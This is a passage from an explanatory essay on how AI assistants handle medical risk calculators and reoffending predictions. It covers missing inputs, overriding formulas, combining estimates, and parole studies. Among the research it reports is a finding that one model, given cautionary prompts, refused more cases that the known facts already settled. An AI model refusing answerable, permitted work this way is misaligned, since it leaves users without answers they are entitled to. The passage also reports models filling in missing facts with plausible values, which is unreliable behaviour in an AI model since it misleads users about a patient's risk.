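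Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, or a generated program where none does, and giving no answer if neither can be trusted. They also found that copying formulas is risky. When they checked the 55 formula descriptions they had been giving the models, 28 were wrong or incomplete.

Small reading errors also add up. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators and a much smaller model read the notes. The small model got 97.5% of the inputs right, but only 86.7% of the final answers were correct. The calculators need about six inputs on average, so if errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the answer, about 86% of answers (0.975⁶) would be right. This calculation is a simplification, because some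 input errors don't make the answer wrong and some wrong answers have other causes.

Zhong and colleagues tested each generated calculator on eight known cases and warn that these tests may miss faults in rarely used parts of the code. An assistant that writes its own program should at least test it on a published worked example and on values just above and below each cut-off.

### Facts the note leaves out

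A missing fact does not always affect the risk category. CHADS2, an older stroke score, gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. Two points or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is at high risk whether or not the note mentions diabetes. But if the only known point is for hypertension and the note doesn't mention diabetes, the total could be one or two, so the category can't be determined.

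Let *S*min and *S*max be the lowest and highest scores still possible, and let *T* be the threshold. The known facts determine the category if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*. Otherwise, someone needs to find out more.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested whether eight models could tell these situations apart. They wrote 94 cases based on 16 scores, and tested each model only on scores it could explain correctly. When the case contained every fact, the models were almost always right. When missing facts left the category undetermined, GPT-5.2 correctly identified this only 11% of the time, or 57% if it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, the eight models made 125 errors, 102 of them by filling in a missing fact with a plausible value.

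Telling the models to be careful had mixed results. A prompt with strong warnings about mistakes raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the open cases from 60% to 77%. But Llama 4 Maverick refused to answer more of the cases that the known facts did settle, so its accuracy on them fell from 81% to 62%. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help them recognise open cases. Newer models may do better, but calculating *S*min and *S*max is simple enough to leave to code.

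### A safer sequence

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built a system that does this. It works in four steps:

1. The model looks for each input, copies the exact words that support it, and marks it as present, absent or unknown. "Denies coughing up blood" means absent. If the note says nothing about coughing up blood, the answer is unknown.
2. Code checks that the quoted words really appear in the note, converts the units and rejects impossible values.
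3. Code works out every score that is still possible.
4. If all of them fall in the same risk category, the system reports it. If not, it asks about one fact that could change the category, then repeats the calculation.

HEART, a score for emergency patients with chest pain, shows how the last two steps work. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate, and 7 or more is high. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, adds 0, 1 or 2 points. If the troponin result is missing and the other facts give a patient 2 points, the total could be anything from 2 to 4. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, so the system requests the result. If the other facts give no points, the total can't exceed 2. The patient is then at low risk on this score whatever the troponin result, so the system doesn't request it.

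Vera Zúñiga tested the system on 1,200 invented emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators, including HEART, CURB-65 and Cockcroft-Gault. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, and each input had a 30% chance of being left out. Zúñiga selected the cases so that, for half of them, the notes were not enough to determine the category. Some notes contained traps, such as unfamiliar units or a reading from an earlier visit. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the facts, and a simulated clinician answered questions.

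Vera Zúñiga compared this system with three alternatives. One asked about every missing fact, and another assumed missing facts were normal. The third was an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, which read the note, asked questions and used the calculator when it chose to. In the last column, the clinician could not answer 10% of questions, got 5% wrong and gave only a range for a quarter of the numbers.

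| Method | Correct category | Questions per patient | Questions that could not matter | Patients placed too low | Correct category, unreliable clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing fact | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Ask only what could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 83.5% |
| Treat missing facts as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 8.5% | 88.0% |

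Asking only the questions that mattered halved the number of questions with no loss of accuracy. Treating missing facts as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. The harm from this depends on how much the notes leave out. In a further simulation with perfect reading and a natural mix of cases, the method put 96% of patients in the right category when 10% of facts were missing, and 82% when half were missing.

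The last column misleadingly shows treating missing facts as normal as the best method, because the figures count a refusal to answer as an error and a method that rarely asks questions rarely gets a "don't know". Assuming missing facts were normal placed 8.4% of patients too low, compared with 0.3% for the system that asked only useful questions.

The agent did very well when the clinician was reliable. On a set of messy notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, it was slightly more accurate than the system using Haiku (99.8% against 98.6%). But when the clinician was unreliable, the agent answered before the facts had settled the category in 2.7% of cases, which the coded system never did. A leading model can therefore manage most of the process itself, but it is still worth having code decide when there is enough information to answer.

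Accuracy in real use would probably be lower than these figures. Invented notes are cleaner and more complete than real ones, and a Claude model wrote these notes for another Claude model to read. In a small comparison with notes written by a different company's model, the Claude-written notes seemed to give Haiku an advantage of about 3 percentage points. The clinician was also simulated. Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, was the only doctor who checked how the system interpreted the scores.

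Vera Zúñiga also tried the extraction step on 584 published case reports from *MedCalc-Bench*. Only 52% contained enough facts to determine the category, including 49% of those for CURB-65 and 13% of those for HEART. Treating missing facts as normal gave the benchmark's category for 69% of the reports. This figure is hard to interpret because the benchmark also treats missing facts as normal, so the mismatches probably have other causes, such as disagreement over how suspicious a patient's symptoms were.

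The same problem affects the German study, where the specialists assumed that missing laboratory results were normal. A system that made the same assumption would have agreed with them even if the assumption was unsafe. If a formula's developers say how to handle a missing value, an assistant should follow their rule. Otherwise, it should treat the value as unknown.

### When the user wants a percentage

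Vera Zúñiga's system stops asking questions once the answers determine the risk category, which suits a doctor choosing between treatments. The daughter wants to know her father's chances, so her assistant sometimes needs to ask more questions.

Her father has three CURB-65 points, for confusion, urea and age. If the admission note did not give his breathing rate, his total could be three or four. Both are in the highest category, so the system would not ask for the rate. But the death rate was 17% for three points and 41.5% for four. The assistant should ask her for the breathing rate and, if she can't find it, give her both figures and explain that his breathing rate determines which one applies.

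If the urea result were missing instead, his total would be two or three. An assistant that assumed a normal result would tell her his risk was 3%, when it might be 17%.

The assistant should also list the facts it used, so that the user can correct them. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a system that returns the inputs and the calculation steps with each result, and rereads the note if a value looks implausible. An assistant with a calculator can also rerun the formula with one fact changed, as the QRISK3 system in *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* could, to show the user how much a doubtful value affects the score.

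### When to link to the official calculator

An assistant that cannot run code can still add up CURB-65, as long as it has the current rules and shows each point. For EuroSCORE II, SCORE2 or PREVENT, it should link to the official calculator rather than attempt the calculation by hand. In the SCORE2 study, the models' risk estimates were off by an average of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points, which is enough to move someone across a treatment threshold. An assistant that can run code should also link to the official calculator if it cannot find a reliable copy of the formula.

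The advisor should search for the link to the calculator, because a remembered address may be out of date or lead to an old version. It can still list each value from the note with its unit and date, and mark anything missing from the note. It might write: "I can't calculate EuroSCORE II reliably here, but this is the official calculator. I've listed the values from your mother's letter for you to enter. Her kidney function isn't in the letter, so you'll need to get that from the clinic first."

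## Choosing between the formula, the AI estimate and both

Suppose the assistant has correctly calculated the father's CURB-65 score, which gives a 17% risk of death within 30 days. The assistant has also read the whole admission note, and itself estimates the risk at 30%. It should settle on a policy for such disagreements before it knows which figure is higher.

One policy is to recommend the formula unless there is a strong reason not to. Another is to recommend whichever source was more accurate when researchers tested both. A third is to give the user both figures, or one figure that combines them.

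### Reasons to prefer the formula when accuracy is equal

The simplest argument for the formula is that formulas have usually matched or beaten expert judgement, while AI estimates have often been poorly calibrated. But AI models are improving, so a policy of preferring the formula needs reasons that would still hold if an AI estimate were just as accurate.

A formula gives the same result for the same inputs, so those five facts give 17% whoever enters them, at any hospital and on any day. An AI estimate can change with the wording of the request, as it did in the brain haemorrhage study.

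The daughter can also check the formula's result and challenge it. CURB-65 counts only new confusion, so if her father has been confused for years because of dementia, she can question that point. Removing it would lower his score to two and the published death rate from 17% to 3%. An assistant can list reasons for its own 30% estimate, but she can't check how much each reason contributed or whether the estimate came from them.

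A formula doesn't change when companies release new AI models, so a ten-year-old test of CURB-65 covers the rule an assistant would use today. A test of an AI estimate covers one model with one prompt, and the company may replace that model within months.

Scale also matters, because one assistant may advise millions of people. If its model overestimates deaths from pneumonia among people in their seventies, every family that asks gets a figure that is too high, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. A popular formula has the same weakness, but its errors are public and don't change. If somebody does a validation study, that one study can reveal the errors to everyone, and a hospital can then correct them.

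### Reasons to distrust the formula

CURB-65 uses five facts, though an admission note may contain fifty, and the formula's death rates are old. Checking the formula's fit will catch some of these problems, but a formula that passes every check can still omit something important about a particular patient.

A formula can also make a poor prediction seem authoritative. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to judges being held less responsible for mistakes when they have a recommendation. If so, recommendations change decisions by protecting judges as well as by informing them. Citing a validated formula's estimate of 17% could protect a doctor in the same way,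 even if the formula is a poor fit for the patient.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book contains the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. A sociologist's equation uses a professor's age, subject and introversion score to give a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

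The broken leg is a good reason for an override because the doctor is certain of it and it almost rules out the trip. It is also so rare that the equation's developers would have had few or no cases to learn from. The father's note might contain a similar fact, such as that his doctors have stopped treating the pneumonia and are only keeping him comfortable. The 17% would then no longer apply to him. A remark that he "looks unwell" is a much weaker reason, since most people admitted with pneumonia look unwell.

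People easily mistake an unusual fact for a decisive one. Dawes and colleagues describe a test of this at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Before the department adopted the rule, Dawes told the rest of the admissions committee that it was already in use and that they would see only applicants who had passed. But he also included any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength that the scores missed. The other members did not notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one.

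### When an override improves accuracy

In a yes/no prediction, an override reverses the formula's answer, so it is right exactly when the formula is wrong. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

Suppose a formula is right in 75 of 100 cases and an assistant overrides 20 of them. If 8 of the overrides are right (40%), the assistant corrects 8 errors and spoils 12 correct predictions. Accuracy falls to 75 + 8 − 12 = 71%. In general,

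accuracy after overrides = *A* + *f*(2*r* − 1)

where *A* is the formula's accuracy, *f* is the share of cases overridden and *r* is the share of overrides that are right.

The assistant in this example has some skill. The formula is wrong in 25% of cases, so random overrides would be right 25% of the time, while the assistant's were right 40% of the time. Its overrides still did harm because most of them were wrong. To break even, it would have to find cases where the formula's errors are twice as common as usual. With a formula that is right 90% of the time, errors in those cases would have to be five times as common as usual.

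A few well-chosen overrides can help a little. If the assistant overrode the formula in only 2 of the 100 cases and those overrides were right 90% of the time, its expected accuracy would be 76.6%.

The rule also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If failing to predict a death is four times as bad as wrongly predicting one, changing "will survive" to "will die" is worthwhile when the change is right more than one time in five. But someone who weighs the errors this way should first lower the formula's threshold for predicting death in all patients, which needs no overrides.

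### How human overrides have turned out

Most of the evidence comes from criminal justice, where staff often have a formal right to change a formula's risk level. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Some of the studies separately analysed the offenders whose ratings staff had changed. Although staff had picked these offenders out as exceptions, the formula's original ratings ranked them more accurately (AUC 0.674) than the changed ratings did (AUC 0.593).

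Staff who override a risk rating usually raise it. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Nearly all the overrides raised the risk level, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) examined a different tool, using the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff there overrode about 15% of ratings, and 94% of those overrides raised the rating. The overrides again made prediction worse.

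Fear of blame may be one cause, since an officer who lowers a rating is likely to be blamed more if the person then commits a serious crime. Some overrides may also have been based on how much harm a new offence would do rather than how likely it was. Many of the people whom federal officers moved into the highest categories had committed sex offences, and an agency may want to supervise them closely even if they are unlikely to reoffend. Close supervision may also prevent some crimes, which would make a justified increase in a rating look like a mistake.

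Bail decisions allow a more careful comparison. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. They also found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives more detail on the judges, who worked in one American city. They overrode the algorithm for 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining, so unlike the probation officers, they did not tend to raise risk levels. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not look inaccurate just for being lenient. On average, the rate of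 pretrial misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm.

In a survey, the more accurate judges gave weight to facts that the algorithm left out, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. The less accurate judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which police had arrested a released defendant for a violent felony. Both groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not use experience to decide whose overrides to trust and would need a record of how each judge's past overrides had turned out.

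People seem able to notice when a score is faulty. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline while a technical fault was producing some incorrect risk scores. After the tool was introduced, the workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was incorrect.

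Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 right answers. Both the baseball experts and the non-experts averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often.

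None of these studies tested overrides by a language model, but a model might share the tendency to adjust upwards. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimated how likely intensive-care patients were to need a ventilator within 24 hours. Changing a patient's breathing measurements to show a strong deterioration raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how far each estimate could rise or fall.

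### Adjusting a formula by odds

Many facts fall short of a broken leg but still seem too relevant to leave out. An assistant can use such a fact to adjust the formula's probability:

new odds = formula's odds × likelihood ratio of the new fact

Suppose a formula gives a patient a 12% risk of death. According to her note, she also needs oxygen, which the formula does not include. Needing oxygen has a likelihood ratio of 4 for death, so we multiply her odds of 12 to 88 by 4. This gives 48 to 88, a risk of 35%.

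This calculation is correct only if the formula does not already reflect part of the new fact. Patients who need oxygen also tend to breathe fast, and the formula may already have raised her estimated risk because of her breathing rate. The likelihood ratio of 4 compares all patients who die with all who survive, but the assistant needs the ratio among patients with the same formula result.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a formula result of 12%, of whom 120 die and 880 survive. If 30% of those who die (36 people) and 15% of those who survive (132 people) need oxygen, the ratio in this group is only 2. Of the 168 patients who need oxygen, 36 die, so the patient's risk is 21%.

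Double counting has made the prediction worse than no adjustment. The original 12% was 9 percentage points too low, and the adjusted 35% is 14 points too high. By the Brier score, changing a prediction helps only if the real risk is closer to the new figure than to the old one, which here means above 23.5%.

The same mistake occurs with tools that predict reoffending. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, guidance from MHS, which publishes such tools, calls it "double dipping" and recommends training staff to avoid it. It also advises staff to treat a problem they have found instead of raising the risk score because of it.

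Ideally, the assistant would find a study that tested the new fact together with the formula. Without one, it can calculate the risk for ratios of 1 and 4 and say that it is probably between 12% and 35%. If that range is too wide to be useful, it should report the formula's 12% and mention that needing oxygen probably makes the risk somewhat higher.

Double counting hardly matters with a broken leg because the likelihood ratio is so extreme. A ratio of 1/1,000 lowers the professor's 90% chance of going to the cinema to 0.9%. If the true ratio is 1/500, the chance is 1.8%, which leads to the same prediction.

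### Recommending the source with the better record

The best argument for the second policy is that it holds formulas and AI estimates to the same standard. Nobody should keep recommending a formula after good studies have shown that an AI estimate is more accurate for the same people. AI models are also improving quickly, while a risk score can go unchanged for decades, so an advisor that always preferred formulas could fall further behind the best available advice every year.

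Which method has the better record can depend on the measure. For one group of prostate cancer patients, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that the AI predicted survival times more accurately than the trained model, but the trained model ranked patients by risk better. The AI's figures might suit a patient making plans, while the trained model would suit a clinic deciding whom to see first.

Small studies can also make the less accurate method look better. Only the cases where the two methods disagree can show which is more accurate. Suppose a study compares yes/no predictions for 200 patients and the methods disagree about 40 of them. If the AI is right about 25 of those and the formula about 15, the AI's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher. But if the methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

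An assistant should therefore prefer an AI estimate only if the comparison covered people like the user and the outcome they are asking about, and both methods used information available at the time of the prediction. The AI should have done better than the formula by more than chance would explain. If the user wants a percentage, the AI's estimates also have to be well calibrated. The assistant should use the same model and prompt as the study, or have evidence that a different model or prompt makes no difference.

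Few AI estimates meet these conditions today. For most questions, no one has directly compared the AI estimate with a published formula, so this policy needs a default. The formula is the better default because its accuracy is usually known.

### Combining the two figures

The case for combining is that different methods make different mistakes. Let the formula's error be *a* and the AI estimate's error be *b*, each measured from the person's real risk. The squared error of their average is

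((*a* + *b*)/2)² = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − (*a* − *b*)²/4.

Averaging therefore always does better than the two methods do on average, unless they give the same figure, but it does not always beat the better method. Suppose the real risk is 17%. If the formula gives 13% and the AI gives 27%, their average is 20%, which is closer than either. If the formula gives 21% and the AI gives 27%, the average is 24%, and the formula alone is closer. An AI that usually overestimates risk will pull most averages too high, so a hospital should correct the AI's calibration before combining its estimates with the formula's.

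Combining the formula with the AI estimate is most useful when one uses information the other lacks. Dawes and colleagues discuss a business study that recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers had information that the models didn't have. But Dawes and colleagues would rather add the missing information to the model, where researchers can test whether it helps.

In June 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues combined AI estimates with trained models in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions* to predict, before surgery, whether lung cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes. They used the records of 767 patients at a Beijing hospital, 104 of whom had this spread. The results may not apply to a published prognostic score, because the task was diagnosis and the comparison was with models trained at the same hospital.

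The researchers gave an AI each patient's history, blood markers and scan report, and the probability from one trained model. They told the AI to make its own estimate first, then revise it using the trained model's probability and the overall rate of spread. They asked five times for each patient, and the table gives the results when they averaged the five answers. Average precision is higher when more of the top-ranked patients have the outcome; random ranking would score about 0.14.

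| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.387 |
| Random forest | 0.752 | 0.402 |
| Four trained models combined, no AI | 0.767 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone | 0.749 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.756 | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with logistic regression | 0.772 | 0.420 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with random forest | 0.781 | 0.415 |

The benefit shown in the last two rows is promising but probably overstated. Yu and colleagues tried 48 combinations (four trained models, three AI models and four ways of combining the five answers), then selected the best ones using the same patients. The AUC was higher than the trained model's in 47 of the 48, but the difference was statistically significant in only 14. For GPT-5.4 nano with the random forest, the gain in average precision could easily have been due to chance.

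The consistent direction of the results still suggests that the AI added something. It may have found useful details in the scan reports, since the trained models were given only a fixed list of facts from those reports. Both measures in the table concern ranking, so they don't show whether a patient could rely on the combined percentage.

An assistant that sees the formula's result before making its own estimate may also give it too much weight. Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B the same current patient data with different earlier risk estimates, which they had made up. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's own by 26 percentage points. Prompts designed to reduce this effect did not make the model reliable. Qwen3-8B is small and ranked these patients hardly better than chance, so leading models may do better. It would still be sensible to record the AI estimate first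 and combine the figures in code, using weights tested on past patients.

If the assistant gives the user both figures, it doesn't have to decide how to weight them. A doctor may find this useful, but the daughter has even less basis than the assistant for choosing between 17% and 30%, and she may believe the one she hopes is true.

The assistant can make better use of the disagreement by looking for its cause. It might find that it entered an input wrongly, or that the note contains a decisive fact that CURB-65 leaves out. If its only reason for disagreeing is a general impression that the father is very ill, it should recommend CURB-65's 17%.

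### Which source to recommend

An AI advisor should usually recommend the formula over its own estimate, because the formula's errors are easier to measure and correct and because most overrides of formulas have made predictions worse. Good evidence comparing the two can change that default for a particular question. A combined figure should replace the formula only after someone has tested that combination on new patients.

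The table applies this to the main situations an assistant will meet. It does not cover questions where official guidance advises against using a prediction to decide on care, such as suicide risk in England.

| Situation | What to recommend | How to use the AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid formula | The formula's result | As a prompt to check for wrong inputs and decisive omitted facts |
| Doubtful formula | A corrected result if a study supports the correction; otherwise the observed rate among similar people | As a rough second opinion, described as untested if nobody has measured its accuracy |
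| No formula | The observed rate in the most similar group that researchers have studied | As a rough range if no observed rate is available, with a clear statement that it is the AI's own judgement |
| AI estimate shown to be better | The AI estimate, from the model and prompt that researchers tested | As the main figure, with the formula's result for comparison |
| Decisive omitted fact | An override that names the fact, then a formula or observed rate for people with that fact | To explain which way the fact changes the risk, without inventing an exact percentage |

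## Reoffending risk: a worked case

A parole lawyer in New York has a hearing in two months. The client is 44 and has served nine years for robbery. The lawyer uploads the client's prison file to an AI assistant and asks, "How likely is he to be rearrested if they let him out?"

Here, unlike with suicide risk in England, the authorities want a formula to inform the decision. As Laqueur and Copus explain in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022), New York changed its law in 2011 so that the parole board would centre its decisions on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. The board then adopted COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that uses facts such as a prisoner's education, age at conviction and plans for life after release. The client's file may well contain a COMPAS score.

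The assistant should first settle which arrests the lawyer means, and over what period. Arrests for shoplifting and armed robbery both count as "rearrested", but a parole commissioner will probably care far more about the second. The choice also affects how accurate any prediction can be. Laqueur and Copus built a model from the records of 4,168 men whom the board released between 2012 and 2015. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest within three years and 0.72 for arrest for a violent felony. The lawyer probably needs an answer for each outcome.

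### How well existing tools predict reoffending

Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with people's unaided opinions. The studies supplied 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgements. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than the opinions did. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for weak study designs and held across populations and settings.

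That supports starting with the tool, but a tool can beat unaided opinion and still predict badly. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The table gives its pooled results for violent reoffending, using only independent tests on more than 100 people.

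| Tool | Tests pooled | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10 (the part of the HCR-20 about a person's history) | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

With an AUC of 0.69, a tool ranks the wrong person higher in about 31 of every 100 pairs. Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration, so for most of these tools there is little evidence on whether a stated risk of 30% is accurate. Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Because the client is a prisoner rather than a psychiatric patient, these figures are a rough guide at best.

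A "high risk" label is also wrong more often than many people would expect. According to a summary of research by Palo Alto University, an average of 41% of the people that violence risk tools rated high risk went on to commit a violent offence (the tools' positive predictive value). About 9% of those rated low risk also did.

As with suicide, this gets worse the rarer the outcome is. If *b* is the base rate, most flags are correct only when the tool's likelihood ratio is above (1 − *b*)/*b*. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this to defendants awaiting trial, whose rate of rearrest for violence is typically 2% to 5%. The likelihood ratio would need to be above 19 at a 5% rate and above 49 at a 2% rate. The ratios researchers have reported for COMPAS are below 19.

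Recalibration does not remove this limit, because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can still correct the percentage that the lawyer asked for.

### GPT-5 and the parole transcripts

The best evidence for using an AI estimate here comes from the same two researchers. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) asked seven language models to judge the risk of rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts. For comparison, they used a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases, each described by 91 facts from official records. Although nobody had trained GPT-5 for the task, it predicted rearrest more accurately than the statistical model.

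The comparison model appears to be the one from their 2022 study, or a close variant of it. If so, GPT-5 outperformed a strong model. The developers of COMPAS call an AUC of 0.76 or more excellent for this kind of prediction, and the 2022 model reached 0.79 for any arrest.

However, 113 cases is a small sample. Suppose 40 of the 113 people were later rearrested and a method's true AUC is 0.79. The standard formula for sampling error then gives a 95% margin of about 0.09, so the measured AUC could easily fall anywhere from 0.70 to 0.88. The margin on the difference between two methods' AUCs is about as large if their errors are moderately correlated. Reducing that margin to 0.03 would take roughly 1,100 transcripts.

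Testing seven models adds to the problem, because the best result in a group is usually partly luck. If all seven had the same true AUC and their errors were moderately correlated, the top model's measured AUC would exceed its true AUC by about 0.045 on average. Repeating the test on new transcripts, with GPT-5 chosen in advance, would remove this advantage.

GPT-5 also had different information. The 91 variables in the 2022 model included age, sentence, type of prison and arrest history. A hearing can reveal much more, including how a man explains his crime, whether he has a job waiting and who he will live with. The comparison therefore doesn't meet Dawes, Faust and Meehl's first condition, that both methods should work from the same data. GPT-5 may have weighed the evidence better than the model did or just had better evidence.

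A parole board doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because it can use the hearing when it decides. The lawyer has a more basic problem because the hearing hasn't happened yet. If the board has refused the client before, there may be a transcript of that hearing, but in New York it could be two years old. Without a transcript, the assistant has only the file, and the study did not test GPT-5 on prison files.

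Information about the outcome may also have leaked into the test. A language model's training data could have included news reports of a notorious rearrest, and the model could have recognised the person from the transcript. This is unlikely to explain much, because New York restricts the sharing of individual arrest records and most rearrests never make the news. A more ordinary possibility is that commissioners mentioned a prisoner's COMPAS score during the hearing. Using the score would be legitimate, but GPT-5 would then have had a formula's result to build on. Running the test again without names or scores would show how much each contributed.

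Another limitation is that researchers can only see whether someone is rearrested after release, and between 2012 and 2015 the board granted parole in about one case in five. If the board refused the men whose answers at the hearing were most worrying, a study of those it released provides little evidence of how well GPT-5 judges such answers.

In 2022, Laqueur and Copus addressed this problem by testing their model on 6,784 men whom the board had refused and who later left prison at the end of their sentences. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately and slightly underestimated their violent arrests. That result is reassuring about the model, but it does not apply to GPT-5, because the board had heard the same words that GPT-5 read. GPT-5 would need its own test on men the board had refused.

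GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions, and this last finding matters most for how the lawyer could use an estimate. Suppose GPT-5 estimates the client's risk at 45% and cites his lack of housing. The lawyer might spend two months finding him a flat and then see the estimate hardly change. With a published formula, the lawyer can work out beforehand how much a new address would change the score.

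### Tests that gave the AI only recorded facts

Earlier language models did worse when they had less to read. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, covering age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The models had to predict whether each person would commit another crime within two years.

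The defendants came from a well-known comparison of COMPAS with members of the public. According to Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020), the 400 volunteers were right about 63% of the time and COMPAS 65% of the time. Predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time, so neither did very well. Mallari and colleagues found that the language models were no better than the public or COMPAS, though on average they came within 2 percentage points of COMPAS.

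All three models predicted too many new crimes, and the excess was greatest for Hispanic defendants. COMPAS and the volunteers predicted close to the right number. Details that should not matter also changed the models' answers. Adding a photograph made the models more accurate, apparently because any image, whatever it showed, changed how they responded. An instruction to avoid discrimination sometimes sharply reduced the number of people they expected to reoffend. Giving the models the COMPAS score or the volunteers' predictions improved their accuracy, which is one reason to wonder whether the parole transcripts contained scores.

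*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, October 2026) reports a test on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC. The researchers first asked GPT-4o mini whether each person would reoffend, and it answered no every time. So they showed it pairs of defendants instead, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each person across nearly 100,000 comparisons.

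The resulting score added nothing significant to the facts already on record. GPT-4o mini mostly picked the person with more past arrests or convictions. That rule is sensible in general, but criminal history happened not to predict rearrest in this group. Even age, the most useful fact, was a weak predictor, so any method had little useful information to work with.

The same researchers had more success predicting how often other scientists would cite a paper. The AI could read each paper's abstract, and its answers clearly improved on predictions from the recorded facts alone. Together with the parole study, this suggests that an AI estimate is most likely to add something when there is informative text that the formula can't use. The evidence is still thin. GPT-4o mini is a small model and older than GPT-5, which came out in 2025, so today's models may do better with both text and recorded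 facts.

The overall level of an AI's predictions is hard to trust in either case. Three models predicted too many new crimes in Florida, and another predicted none in Washington. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, found that AI models gave invented offenders higher risk ratings than human experts did. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they put more weight on the past and less on recent improvement. Because the offenders were invented, the study can't show who was right. A parole lawyer would still want to know that the models give less weight to recent improvement, since it is usually central to the client's case.

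### What an accurate prediction leaves out

Every figure so far concerns arrests, charges or convictions, which are only a partial record of the crimes people commit. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and police arrest others who have done nothing wrong. These errors are unevenly spread because police watch some neighbourhoods much more closely than others. A formula that perfectly predicted arrests would reproduce that pattern.

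Laqueur and Copus cite evidence that unequal policing mainly affects offences such as drug possession, where officers have more discretion. This is partly why they chose violent felony arrests as a second outcome. Arrests for violence are a better record of behaviour but harder to predict, so the lawyer faces a trade-off.

Convictions can also mismeasure reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It predicts whether someone will return to prison under a new sentence within five years. Courts there can be so slow that a person returns to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence, which could be miscounted as reoffending. Singh and Castillo wrote rules with sentencing specialists to exclude such cases, then applied them to about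 17,500 releases.

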